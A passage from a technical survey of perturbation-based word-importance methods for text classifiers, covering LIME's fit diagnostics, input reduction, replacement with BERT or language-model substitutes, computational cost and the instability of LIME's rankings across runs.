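The scores describe the surrogate, so they describe the classifier only as far as the surrogate approximates it. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier may be so nonlinear, even near one text, that no linear model is faithful to it. They recommend estimating the quality of the fit from the samples and showing that estimate to the user.

The LIME package returns such an estimate with every explanation. It is the weighted $R^2$,

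$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \pi_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i \pi_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2},$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the surrogate's prediction for sample $i$ and $\bar{y}$ is the weighted average output. A value of 1 means that the surrogate reproduces every output, and 0 means that it does no better than always predicting the average. The package also returns the surrogate's prediction for the original text, which the user can compare with the classifier's real output.

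| | $R^2$ | Classifier's output on the full text | Surrogate's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy A | 0.67 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Toy B | 0.36 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

These figures come from the equal-weight fits. Both surrogates mispredict the classifier's output on the text they are supposed to explain, and Toy A's prediction isn't a valid probability. In Toy B, the $R^2$ of 0.36 means that the two scores miss most of the variation in the classifier's output. A reader who saw only the score of 0 for "bad" might wrongly conclude that the word doesn't matter.

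A low $R^2$ can also have less serious causes. If many words each contribute a little, a surrogate limited to ten of them will fit poorly even when the classifier is exactly linear. Raising the limit would show whether this is the reason. $R^2$ also depends on the size of the errors relative to the variation in the outputs, so it can be low even when the errors are tiny, if the outputs barely vary.

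A tutorial for ELI5's *TextExplainer* shows where such checks help and where they fail. The tool measures the surrogate's fit on shortened texts that were not used to train it. It reports how often the surrogate and the classifier assign the same label, giving more weight to texts close to the original. It also reports the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart their probabilities are and is 0 for a perfect match.

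In the tutorial, a classifier assigned a message about kidney stones to a medical newsgroup with probability 0.995. The surrogate agreed with the classifier on 99% of the new samples, with a divergence of 0.02. Deleting six terms related to the surrogate's explanation, including "kidney", "stones" and "medication", lowered the probability to 0.376. This supports the explanation but doesn't confirm its ranking of the words.

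The tutorial's next classifier is artificial. It chooses the medical label if the message contains "medication" or has an odd number of characters. The surrogate identified "medication" but could not represent the message's length. The problem was visible in the metrics, as agreement fell to 79% and the divergence rose to 0.33. Adding a feature for whether the length was odd or even raised agreement to 100%.

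A surrogate can fit a classifier closely and still mislead users about how it works. Another classifier in the tutorial used sequences of four or five characters instead of whole words. The word-based surrogate agreed with it on 92% of samples with a divergence of 0.02, but a user couldn't tell from those numbers that the classifier works on parts of words. LIME had deleted only whole words, so the samples contained no evidence about smaller pieces.

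Label agreement alone can be even less informative. When the tutorial changed at most three characters per sample, the surrogate predicted the same label as the classifier 99.9% of the time. But the divergence was 0.71, because almost every sample kept its original label and the surrogate learned little about what affected the probability. A high score therefore shows only that the surrogate matches the classifier on the kind of shortened text that LIME generated, though a low score is still a good reason to reject an explanation.

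## How classifiers respond to text with words missing

Leave-one-out deletion and LIME both run a classifier on texts with words removed. For example, deleting "masterpiece" from "It's a masterpiece." leaves "It's a .", which is unlike a normal review. If the probability of "positive" then falls, the cause could be the missing word or the broken sentence. Researchers call text that is unlike the training data "out-of-distribution" input, and they disagree about how much it distorts word scores.

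*Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) uses this review to describe an extreme case. Suppose a classifier labels every ungrammatical text negative. Deletion scores then don't show which words carry the sentiment. In a positive review, deleting almost any word breaks the grammar and flips the label, so almost every word gets a high score. In a negative review, the label stays negative after each deletion, so the words score about zero.

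Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, describe a classifier that rated "It's also, clearly, great fun." positive with probability 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowered this to 0.890, a large effect for a comma. They attribute such drops to networks' tendency to give lower probabilities on unusual input.

Deleting some words probably damages a sentence more than deleting others. Removing the adjective from "a superb film" leaves a grammatical phrase, but removing the noun doesn't. If broken grammar lowers the classifier's output, nouns and verbs will rank higher for a reason unrelated to the label. Unlike older classifiers, large language models can also refuse the task. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that unnatural text may cause such refusals, and a scoring method could count a refusal as evidence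 that the missing word was important.

### Questions cut to one or two words

Feng and colleagues studied what happens when many words are missing. Their procedure, input reduction, removes the words that seem to matter least:

1. Estimate each word's leave-one-out score for the predicted label.
2. Delete the word with the lowest score.
3. Repeat with the shortened text, stopping before the prediction changes.

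To find the shortest texts, they also tried removing each of several low-scoring words at each step, instead of only the lowest-scoring one. They applied this to networks for three tasks: answering questions about a paragraph (SQuAD), judging how two sentences are related (SNLI), and answering questions about a picture (VQA). They shortened only the question or the second sentence, so the network still received the complete paragraph, first sentence or picture.

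When the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was cut to the single word "did", the network still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. The reduced texts averaged 2.3 words for both kinds of question and 1.5 words for the sentence pairs.

People could not match the networks' accuracy on the reduced texts. The table gives human accuracy on examples that the networks had answered correctly. Because reduction keeps the prediction, the networks were also right on every reduced version. The last column is for networks that Feng and colleagues later trained to be less confident on reduced texts.

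| Task | People, original text | People, reduced text | People, reduced text after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a paragraph (F1) | 80.6% | 31.7% | 51.6% |
| Sentence pairs, "follows" | 76.4% | 27.7% | 32.4% |
| Sentence pairs, "neutral" | 55.4% | 52.7% | 50.5% |
| Sentence pairs, "contradicts" | 76.2% | 60.6% | 63.9% |
| Questions about a picture | 76.1% | 40.6% | 51.9% |

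The researchers also asked people to choose between each reduced text and a version of the same length with words removed at random. For the paragraph questions, people preferred the reduced version only 54% of the time, so the reduced questions looked almost random to them.

In one reduction, the question began as "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", and the paragraph it asked about named the practice grounds of two teams. The procedure removed "Broncos" first. After that, a reader could not tell which team the question meant, but the network kept answering with the Broncos' practice ground at about the same confidence.

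### The shifting heatmap

Leave-one-out scores can also change sharply during a reduction. Feng and colleagues started with the question "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" After removing "contest", they removed "QuickBooks", the word with the lowest score, and "advertisement" fell from most to least important.

This looks alarming, but it can also happen with a sensible classifier and ordinary text. In Toy A, "superb" and "wonderful" both score 0 in "superb wonderful film", because either is enough for a positive label. After "superb" is deleted, the score of "wonderful" rises from 0 to 0.8. In the notation used for leave-one-out deletion, removing word $j$ changes the score of word $i$ by

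$$s_i(x) - s_i(x_{-j}) = \sum_{W \text{ containing } i \text{ and } j} I(W).$$

The right-hand side adds up every interaction that involves both words. It can be large even when $s_j$ is zero, as in Toy A. A shifting heatmap is therefore evidence of interactions and doesn't necessarily mean the classifier is malfunctioning. Feng and colleagues similarly argue that a heatmap suggests the classifier adds up separate contributions from the words, which is misleading when the classifier combines them in other ways.

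### Overconfidence as an explanation

Feng and colleagues attribute the nonsensical questions to the networks, not to leave-one-out deletion. Training rewards high confidence on normal examples but never low confidence on nonsense. On this view, a low score for "Broncos" correctly shows that the network makes little use of the word. But they add that leave-one-out deletion would miss a fault that appears only after several words are removed.

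They tested a remedy by training the networks further to maximise

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log f(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x}} H\big(f(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})\big),$$

where $f(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the correct label, $\tilde{x}$ runs over the reduced texts, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The entropy $H$ is highest when the network spreads its probability evenly over the labels, so the second term rewards uncertainty about nonsense. Accuracy on ordinary text changed by less than a point. Reduced paragraph questions grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words on average, and the Tesla question now stopped at "spend Astor money on ?". Training on randomly shortened texts didn't have this effect.

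This supports the overconfidence explanation, but the remedy can't fix a post-hoc explanation of the original network, because it produces a different network and any new scores apply to that one.

Later evidence makes it less certain that poor confidence estimates are the main cause. Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, repeated the experiment with BERT and XLNet, pretrained networks whose confidence tends to match their accuracy better. If the explanation were right, the reduced questions should have been longer, but their average length was between one and three tokens on all six datasets.

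The reduced questions also seem to contain some real information. Networks trained on one dataset did better on reduced questions from another than on randomly shortened ones, closing 47% of the gap between the randomly shortened questions and the full ones. When Longpre and colleagues penalised networks for confidence on reduced questions, performance on unfamiliar datasets fell by an average of 2.7 points, although the effect varied widely. They conclude that a network may be using signals that help it predict correctly but make no sense to people.

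For SQuAD, the most common reduced question was an empty one (40% of cases). The network could often find the answer from the paragraph alone, and then low scores for all the question's words would be correct. BERT was more confident on the reduced question than on the original in 85% of cases. The procedure partly selects for this result, because it removes whichever word leaves confidence highest, so the 85% figure is not clear evidence of overconfidence.

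### Replacing a word with likely alternatives

If broken text is the problem, an obvious response is to put another word in the gap. Harbecke and Alt and Kim and colleagues proposed almost the same method in 2020. Both use BERT as a masked language model, which suggests words for the gap. The output "without" word $i$ becomes an average over the possible substitutes:

$$f(x_{-i}) \approx \sum_{w} p(w \mid x_{-i})\, f(x_{i \leftarrow w}).$$

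Here $p(w \mid x_{-i})$ is the probability BERT gives to word $w$ in the gap, and $x_{i \leftarrow w}$ is the text with $w$ placed there. The candidates include the original word. The importance score is the classifier's output on the original text minus this average. Harbecke and Alt subtract the probabilities directly, while Kim and colleagues, who call the method input marginalization, first convert both to log-odds.

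In the "great fun" example, one of BERT's possible replacements for the comma is "not", which produces "clearly not great fun" and lowers the positive probability to 0.457. But BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.002, so this replacement lowers the average by about 0.001.

BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, and trying each one as a substitute takes a separate model call. Kim and colleagues keep only candidates with a probability above 0.00001, an average of 791 per position. The resulting scores correlated at 0.9999 with those from the full vocabulary. Harbecke and Alt instead sample 100 substitutes for each word from BERT's probabilities.

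#### A different comparison

Unlike deletion, which compares a word with its absence, replacement compares it with the words likely to appear in its place. Kim and colleagues give the example of "bit", which softened "disappointing" in a negative review. It made the review less negative than likely alternatives such as "very" would have, so it counted against the negative label. Their zero-erasure baseline, which puts a padding token in the word's place, did not detect this effect.

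The substitutes can also add their own sentiment. Harbecke and Alt examined the negative review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", in which "forced" scored highly under replacement but not under deletion. The table shows some of the words BERT supplied.

| Word in place of "forced" | Times drawn out of 100 | P(negative) |
|---|---|---|
| familiar | 9 | 1.00 |
| warm | 4 | 0.0007 |
| cold | 3 | 1.00 |
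| ancient | 3 | 0.07 |
| beautiful | 2 | 0.0001 |

Filling the gap may make the sentence more natural, but "warm" or "beautiful" also makes the review positive. The score for "forced" then partly reflects the added word, not just the loss of "forced". This is the textual version of what Li and Janson call spoofing.

Replacement scores differ considerably from deletion scores. Harbecke and Alt found an average correlation between the two of 0.60 on sentence pairs, 0.52 on film reviews and 0.25 on judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The low correlation for grammar makes sense because deleting a word often changes the correct answer, so the classifier may be responding properly to the shortened sentence.

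#### The case for replacement

Kim and colleagues tested their method by replacing the top-ranked words in 700 film-review sentences with words drawn from BERT. The probability of the predicted label fell faster with their ranking than with rankings from padding or unknown tokens, as it should if their ranking is better. Their method also gave words that people had marked as neutral a lower average score, 0.053 compared with 0.175 for zero erasure.

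In another, less encouraging experiment, they trained BERT further on film reviews so that it would suggest better substitutes, then scored the same classifier again. The score of "movie" fell from 0.631 to 0.321 and that of "film" from 0.256 to 0.007. They regard this as an improvement, since neither word expresses an opinion. But the classifier hadn't changed, so the scores depend on the language model as well as on the classifier they are supposed to explain.

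### Replacement put to the test

Pham and colleagues then tested whether realistic substitutes produce better scores. They used BERT-based classifiers for film reviews, sentence pairs and questions about long passages. On complete texts, the classifiers' accuracy was 88%, 91% and 69% respectively. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy they lost on altered texts.

| Change to the text | Film reviews | Sentence pairs | Long passages |
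|---|---|---|---|
| One token deleted | 3.5 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| One token replaced using BERT | 2.2 | 4.9 | 0.2 |
| LIME's random deletions | 16.4 | 25.7 | 17.9 |

Deleting one token does little harm, so replacing it with a realistic substitute would help little. With about half the words missing, as in LIME's samples, accuracy on the long passages fell to 51%. Some of that loss must come from missing evidence, since a person couldn't classify many of these texts either, and the table doesn't separate this from the effect of broken grammar. Even so, the objection applies much more strongly to LIME than to leave-one-out deletion.

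#### Predictable words

Replacement also has a flaw that a better language model would make worse. Suppose BERT gives the original word a probability of $q$. For that candidate the text doesn't change, so the score in probability is

$$s_i = (1 - q)\big(f(x) - \bar{f}_{\text{other}}\big),$$

where $\bar{f}_{\text{other}}$ is the average output over the other candidates. The score can't be larger than $1 - q$, however strongly the classifier relies on the word.

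In a review that calls a film "a good stepping stone" for its director, BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 0.979, so the word's score can be at most 0.021. In a sentence about hot air balloons, the limit for "hot" is 0.0003. Pham and colleagues randomized the weights in the classifier's last layer three times, and the scores of such words stayed near zero each time. Across the three datasets, BERT's top prediction was the original word for 49% to 65% of tokens, and its average confidence on those tokens was above 0.8.

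This limit is weaker when scores are measured in log-odds and the classifier is very confident. If $f(x)$ is 0.999, $q$ is 0.98 and every other candidate lowers the output to zero, the log-odds still fall from 6.9 to 3.8. That case is extreme, though, and Pham and colleagues found the near-zero scores using log-odds.

Leaving the original word out of the average would remove the limit, but the remaining candidates are often words to which BERT assigns almost no probability, so the classifier would again receive strange text. A near-zero score is reasonable as a measure of how much information a word adds to its context, but it is a poor measure of whether the classifier uses that word.

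#### Tests that favour their own removal rule

Pham and colleagues reproduced Kim and colleagues' favourable result, then showed that it depended on which version of the test they used. Both versions below take out up to 20% of a text, starting with the top-ranked words, either by deleting the words or by having BERT replace them. The score is the predicted label's probability, averaged over the steps, and a lower score means a better ranking.

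| Dataset and test | Ranking from replacement | Ranking from leave-one-out deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, words deleted | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| Film reviews, words replaced | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| Sentence pairs, words deleted | 0.391 | 0.251 |
| Sentence pairs, words replaced | 0.282 | 0.333 |

Each method scored best on the test that removed words the same way it did. Pham and colleagues argue that the same bias affects comprehensiveness and sufficiency, two common tests that delete words or keep only the top-ranked ones.

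The removal rule also matters for newer models. *ICE* (2026) compared faithfulness results for attention and gradient scores under deletion and under replacement with retrieved text. On short film reviews, deletion tended to give results 8 to 9 percentage points higher. On long reviews, replacement gave higher results for most models, and one Llama model scored 91.8% with replacement and 71.3% with deletion. The suggested reason is that deleting most of a long review leaves badly damaged text, while replacement preserves its length.

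Pham and colleagues therefore turned to tests less tied to a removal rule. In one, they removed the top-ranked words from all the texts, trained a new classifier on the resulting texts and measured how far its accuracy fell. Leave-one-out deletion did slightly better than replacement in one of six comparisons, and the other five showed no significant difference. On all three datasets, deletion's rankings also agreed more closely with the words people had highlighted, with an F1 score of 0.23 against 0.09 on the long passages. The retraining result is more relevant to faithfulness, and it gives no reason to prefer replacement to deletion, contrary to what Kim and colleagues, Harbecke and Alt, and Hase and colleagues had expected.

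#### Replacement inside LIME

The results for LIME were better. Pham and colleagues kept its random choice of which words to remove but filled each gap with BERT's most likely suggestion. The resulting word rankings did better than standard LIME's in all nine retraining comparisons, by 0.1 to 6.6 percentage points. The largest margin came from a test that deleted words, as standard LIME does, so a removal rule shared by the test and the new method can't explain the improvement.

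Using BERT's suggestions did not improve the agreement between LIME's rankings and people's judgments. On film reviews, the F1 score was 0.557 with the suggestions and 0.568 without them. The more natural samples do seem to have made LIME's rankings somewhat more faithful to the classifier, although the retraining tests covered only short film reviews and phrases.

### Perturbed texts written by language models

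BERT fills gaps using the surrounding words, but a large language model can also follow instructions about what kind of text to write. *LLiMe* (Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues, 2025) uses such a model to write the whole neighbourhood of texts to which LIME fits its surrogate. The new texts can use words that the original doesn't contain, and the procedure ensures that they cover every label. LIME's deletions may not do this, because removing words from a strongly positive review may never produce a negative one. The method can also return the edits that would most change the prediction.

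Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, object that free rewriting changes vocabulary, tone and syntax all at once, so a linear surrogate can't tell which change mattered. Their method controls the rewriting more tightly:

1. Choose which words to keep and which to blank out.
2. Have a language model fill the blanks while leaving the other words exactly as they were. For half the samples, it tries to preserve the predicted label, and for the other half it tries to change it.
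3. Run the classifier on the completed texts and fit a weighted linear surrogate, as in LIME.

Each weight is the average of two measures of similarity to the original text, one based on shared words and the other on meaning. Each explanation uses only 20 texts, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in the main experiment.

#### Results against human highlights

Mihaila and colleagues tested the method on 150 texts that BERT-based classifiers had labelled correctly. Fifty came from each of three datasets: film reviews, hateful or offensive posts (HateXplain) and ungrammatical sentences (CoLA). They used ROC-AUC to compare each word ranking with the words that people had highlighted. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen highlighted word ranks above a randomly chosen unhighlighted one, so random rankings score about 0.5.

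| Method | Film reviews | Hateful or offensive posts | Ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM scores highest on each dataset, ahead even of integrated gradients, which needs access to the network's internals. LLiMe produced no valid explanation for 86% of the hateful or offensive posts, probably because the language model's safety filters blocked the rewriting.

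But LIME's scores are suspiciously low, even if deletions turn a sentence into nonsense and so provide no signal about grammar, as Mihaila and colleagues suggest. A method with no signal should score about 0.5. LIME scored 0.255 on the ungrammatical sentences, which means that it consistently ranked the highlighted words near the bottom. Reversing its rankings would give 0.745 on those sentences and 0.664 on the posts, both better than LIME-LLM.

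A mix-up of labels could explain all three of LIME's results, though this is only a hypothesis. The LIME package explains the second label by default. In the usual numbering, that label is "acceptable" for the grammar dataset and "normal" for the posts, and the test excluded both classes. If the comparison kept the default, words that supported the predicted label would have received negative scores on those two datasets. On the film reviews, which were half positive and half negative, the error would have reversed about half the rankings and left the average near 0.5.

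Mihaila and colleagues also give LIME's default kernel width as 0.75. The default for text is 25 (KDnuggets, *Explain NLP Models with LIME*, 2022; DIANNA, *Source code for lime_text*), which corresponds to a bandwidth of 0.25 after rescaling. With a bandwidth of 0.75, a text missing half its words would have a weight of 0.93 instead of 0.50. If someone passed 0.75 directly to the text package, a text missing only a tenth of its words would have a weight below one ten-billionth, leaving the surrogate almost nothing to fit. The figure may just be a mistake in the paper, but the LIME row is not a safe baseline.

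Agreement with human highlights is also a particularly favourable test for LIME-LLM. To change the label, it tends to blank out words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words, and its instructions forbid replacing them with synonyms. The researchers had also refined the prompts using examples of important words. Some of the agreement with people may therefore reflect which words the language model picks out as important rather than how the classifier behaves.

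The experiments don't include a faithfulness test that could settle this, such as one on a classifier with a known rule. *From Plausible to Actionable* also notes that language models can favour text written by language models. If the classifier is itself a language model, a fluent generated sentence could change its output for reasons unrelated to the replaced words.

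## Model calls and repeatability

Most of the computation in scoring words goes to running the classifier. LIME needs thousands of runs per text, and LIME-LLM adds more computation by having a language model write the perturbed texts. LIME's scores also vary with its random choice of deletions, so a user who wants the same word ranking every time may need many more runs than the default.

### Counting the runs

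The table lists the number of model calls needed for one text, treating every token as a separate word. The two erasure rows are for a network with twelve layers of 768 units, as in the smaller standard version of BERT. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so the last column would need a network of the same size that accepts longer texts.

| Method | 20 tokens | 300 tokens | 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
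| Leave-one-out deletion | 21 | 301 | 3,001 |
| LIME, default settings | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Erasing the hidden state at each position in each layer | 241 | 3,601 | 36,001 |
| Erasing each unit in each layer | 9,217 | 9,217 | 9,217 |
| Learned masks, once trained | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The erasure rows overstate the computation needed by about half, because a run with something erased in layer 8, for example, can reuse the original results for the earlier layers.

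Learned masks, such as those of DiffMask, take little compute per text only because most of the computation happens earlier, in training. Suppose training goes through 10,000 texts ten times, and each time it reaches a text, it runs the classifier on the original and on a masked copy, then makes one backward pass. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two runs, the total is equivalent to 400,000 model calls. That many calls would cover 80 texts with LIME. With leave-one-out deletion (LOO), they would cover about 130 texts of 3,000 words or 19,000 texts of 20 words.

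Each call also takes more computation on a longer text. *AttriBoT* estimates that one run of a network with $P$ parameters on $T$ tokens takes about $2PT$ arithmetic operations. LOO on a text of $n$ words processes about $n^2$ tokens, so a text ten times as long takes about a hundred times as much computation. LIME's copies contain about half of the text's words on average, so 5,000 copies contain about $2{,}500n$ tokens. LOO therefore takes more computation than LIME above about 2,500 words, although it uses fewer calls up to about 5,000 words.

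The estimate leaves out the step in which attention compares every token with every other. In a network with the dimensions above, this step adds less than 1% to the computation in a run on 20 tokens, but about 65% in a run on 3,000.

Batching, or running many texts through the network at once, saves time without reducing the arithmetic. It works well for LOO and LIME because both can create every perturbed text before running any of them. Shorter texts in a batch usually need filler tokens to match the longest. LOO's copies are about the same length and need little filler, but LIME's range from nearly complete to empty, so it helps to sort them by length first. Batching is less useful for a step-by-step procedure such as input reduction. With exact LOO scores, reducing a 20-word question could take 210 calls in 20 rounds, and each round could start only after the previous one finished.

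### Cheaper leave-one-out scores for large models

LOO becomes slow when each run uses a large language model. *AttriBoT* combines several ways of approximating LOO scores and tests them on questions about a document. It scores sentences or paragraphs by their effect on the log-likelihood of the model's answer. The main target model is a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

The first saving comes from caching. Llama processes text from left to right, so what it computes for a token depends only on that token and earlier ones. When the 30th of 40 sentences is deleted, the stored results for the first 29 are still valid. In theory, this halves the work across all the deletions. The measured speed-up was about 1.6 times, and the scores changed only by rounding error. BERT can't reuse results this way because each token can influence all the others.

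Grouping saves more computation but is approximate. It first deletes whole paragraphs one at a time and keeps the few with the highest scores. It then deletes single sentences from a text containing only those paragraphs. For ten paragraphs of four sentences each, keeping two paragraphs takes 18 runs instead of 40, and eight of those are on a much shorter text. By *AttriBoT*'s formula, this reduces the work by a factor of 3.75.

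Grouping assumes that a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. The correlation between the two was 0.97 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Repeated facts can break this assumption, since each copy may score near zero while the other remains. If the copies are in different paragraphs and the search discards one, the other can score high even though it didn't in the full document.

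Using a smaller model from the same family to score the large model's answer saves the most computation. On HotpotQA, scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama correlated at 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter Llama correlated at 0.88. These correlations depend on the sizes of the scores, so a few sentences with very large effects could make them high even if the other sentences were in the wrong order.

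A more careful version uses the stand-in only to discard sentences, then scores the rest with the large model. The ten sentences that the 8-billion-parameter model ranked highest included 85% of those the large model scored unusually high.

Stand-ins from a different family did somewhat worse. Using a stand-in to look for faults is also risky, because it might not share them. For example, a separately trained newsgroup classifier might not rely on the word "Posting" at all.

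Together, these methods sped up scoring the document more than 300 times, making it 30 times faster than generating the answer. At that speed, agreement with human-marked evidence was about 10% lower than for exact LOO. *AttriBoT* doesn't test single words, whose effects are usually smaller and depend more on their neighbours.

### Fewer samples for a linear fit

ContextCite, a method from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, is closer to LIME. As *AttriBoT* describes it, ContextCite keeps or removes each passage at random, records the log-odds of the answer, and fits a linear model by lasso regression. Lasso penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which sets many of them to exactly zero. If only a few passages matter, lasso can often identify them with fewer model runs than there are passages.

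*AttriBoT* reports that its shortcuts were as accurate as ContextCite with orders of magnitude less computation. However, it measured accuracy by agreement with exact LOO scores, and ContextCite's linear fit to random removals estimates something different. In Toy A, for example, only the linear fit gives "superb" and "wonderful" any credit. The comparison is good evidence about which method approximates LOO with the least computation, but it can't show which method's scores are more faithful.

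Another way to reduce the number of model runs is to choose the perturbed inputs instead of drawing them at random. In *Green LIME*, Stadler, Müller and Harman (2025) use the statistical theory of experimental design to find the inputs that would make the fitted coefficients most precise. Their method places most samples close to a few chosen points. They tested it on a function of one variable, with ten samples per fit, and repeated each fit 100 times. The average error was lower than with LIME's random samples at 10 of the 11 points explained, by amounts ranging from almost nothing to 21%. At the remaining point, it was 35% higher.

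That example is very different from a text classifier, whose inputs are lists of ones and zeros that may represent hundreds of words. Stadler and colleagues suggest that the approach would also work for images represented this way, but they don't test it.

They also point out that LIME wastes runs on samples whose weights are close to zero. For text, this waste is moderate at the default bandwidth. By the standard formula for effective sample size, $(\sum_i \pi_i)^2 / \sum_i \pi_i^2$, the 5,000 weighted copies of a long text are equivalent to about 3,300 equally weighted ones at that bandwidth, but only about 840 at a bandwidth of 0.05. Drawing more copies that are missing just a few words would avoid much of this loss.

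### How much LIME's scores vary between runs

LOO has no random step. If the classifier is deterministic, as most are after training, the words in a text get the same scores every time. Batching or caching can cause tiny rounding differences, but these could only reorder words whose scores are almost equal.

LIME deletes different sets of words on each run, so it fits the surrogate to different data. The coefficients vary between runs because the surrogate can't reproduce some of the classifier's behavior, such as interactions between words or the effects of words left out of a ten-word explanation. If the classifier's output were a sum of separate word effects and the surrogate included every word, any sufficiently large sample would give almost the same coefficients. The variation shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many model calls.

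LIME's results vary more between runs for some texts than for others. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran LIME 100 times on each of several newsgroup messages. For a message that the classifier had to assign to either electronics or cryptography, the top three words were always "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom". For messages about Christianity or atheism, the top six words could change from run to run. The classifiers were naive Bayes models, whose log-odds are a sum of separate word effects. This makes them an easy case for LIME, and a neural network may well give less stable results.

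Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, examined three such networks: BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. They compared LIME's ranking from 5,000 samples with its rankings from other sample sizes between 1,000 and 7,000. Average similarity, where 100% means identical rankings, was 82% for short posts (about 11 tokens), 84% for descriptions of symptoms (29 tokens) and 71.5% for film reviews (230 tokens). Each comparison changed both the sample size and the random draw, so the figures don't show the effect of either alone. For the film reviews, rankings were especially unstable below about 4,000 samples.

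#### Pathology reports of up to 3,000 tokens

LIME can need far more than its default of 5,000 samples to give stable explanations of longer documents. Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025), in *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, studied a network that reads cancer pathology reports and either assigns labels, such as the tumour's site and cell type, or declines to answer. With the default number of samples, LIME's explanation of the same report changed from run to run. After repeated runs on hundreds of reports, they concluded that about 50,000 samples were close to the minimum for stable results.

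Using LIME raised the time per report from a few seconds to a few minutes. Explaining 1,000 reports would have taken roughly 80 hours with LIME, compared with about 50 minutes with a version of the gradient × input shortcut. The researchers wanted to look for patterns across some 13,000 reports, which would have taken about six weeks with LIME. They used the gradient method instead and judged its explanations comparable to LIME's.

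Ten times as many samples should reduce the random variation by a factor of only about 3.2, the square root of ten. For a 3,000-word text, LOO takes 3,001 model calls, which is about 60% of LIME's default of 5,000 but only 6% of the 50,000 needed here.

### Making LIME repeatable

The simplest remedy is to fix the seed, the number that determines the software's random choices, so that every run deletes the same words. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) recommends this or a deterministic choice of samples. A fixed seed lets someone else reproduce a published explanation, but it doesn't make the scores more precise. If "slurred" ranks third with one seed and eighth with another, fixing the seed hides that difference from the reader.

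Running LIME with several seeds and reporting how much each word's score varies is more informative. Ten runs of 5,000 samples use as many model calls as one run of 50,000, and a final fit can use all the samples together. The user can also estimate this variation without extra model calls by repeatedly drawing 5,000 of the stored results at random, allowing repeats, and refitting the surrogate each time.

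#### S-LIME

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, use a statistical test to decide how many samples are enough. Their method applies when the surrogate selects its features (words, in the case of text) one at a time. At each step, it looks for the feature that correlates most strongly with the part of the output that the surrogate doesn't yet explain:

1. Draw an initial set of samples, for example 1,000, and run the classifier on them.
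2. Find the two features with the highest correlations, $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$.
3. Test whether the leader's advantage is large enough that a new random draw would probably put the same feature first.
4. If it is, select that feature and look for the next one. If not, calculate how many samples would be needed, draw more and start again.

The test accepts the leader when

$$\hat c_1 - \hat c_2 > z_\alpha \sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2}{n}},$$

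where $n$ is the number of samples, $\hat\sigma^2$ is the estimated variance of the difference for one sample, and $z_\alpha$ sets how strict the test is. The 2 is there because both the current draw and the imagined new one contain random error. If the observed lead is only $z$ times the square root, the method increases the sample size to about

$$n' = n\left(\frac{z_\alpha}{z}\right)^2.$$

At the common 5% level, $z_\alpha$ is 1.645. A lead with $z = 0.5$ would then require almost eleven times as many samples.

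Zhou and colleagues explained each case 20 times and compared the sets of top five features using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features two sets share divided by the number that appear in either.

| Case explained | LIME | S-LIME | Most samples allowed for S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumour, random forest | 0.59 | 0.85 | 10,000 |
| Risk of sepsis, recurrent network, patient 1 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 100,000 |
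| Risk of sepsis, recurrent network, patient 2 | 0.18 | 0.78 | 100,000 |

LIME used only 1,000 samples in each case, so much of the improvement probably came from S-LIME's larger samples. The test is useful because it can stop early when the ranking is clear. None of these cases involved text. The test would suit explanations of six words or fewer in the LIME package, because only then does the package select words one at a time.

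Increasing the sample size cannot break a true tie. In Toy A, "superb" and "wonderful" are equally important, so S-LIME would keep drawing samples until it reached its limit, then pick one by chance. It would be better to report the tie.

Zhou and colleagues mention two other versions of LIME that deal with the problem differently. A Bayesian version measures how uncertain an explanation is, but requires the user to choose prior assumptions about the scores. A deterministic version uses existing training examples instead of random samples, so it needs access to the training data, and it works poorly if few of the examples resemble the case being explained.

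A stable surrogate can still describe the classifier poorly. Zhou and colleagues warn that a linear model with a few features may not suit a recurrent network, even when S-LIME returns the same features every time. In *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of LIME's variants, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) therefore treat stability, fidelity and efficiency as separate problems and note that solving one can make another worse.

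### Swapping synonyms

LIME's ranking can also change when someone edits the text slightly. Burger and colleagues looked for synonym swaps that would alter the ranking as much as possible without changing the classifier's label. In a description of symptoms, they changed "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently". The predicted diagnosis was still peptic ulcers, but the word "joint", from "joint pain", fell from third place to eleventh.

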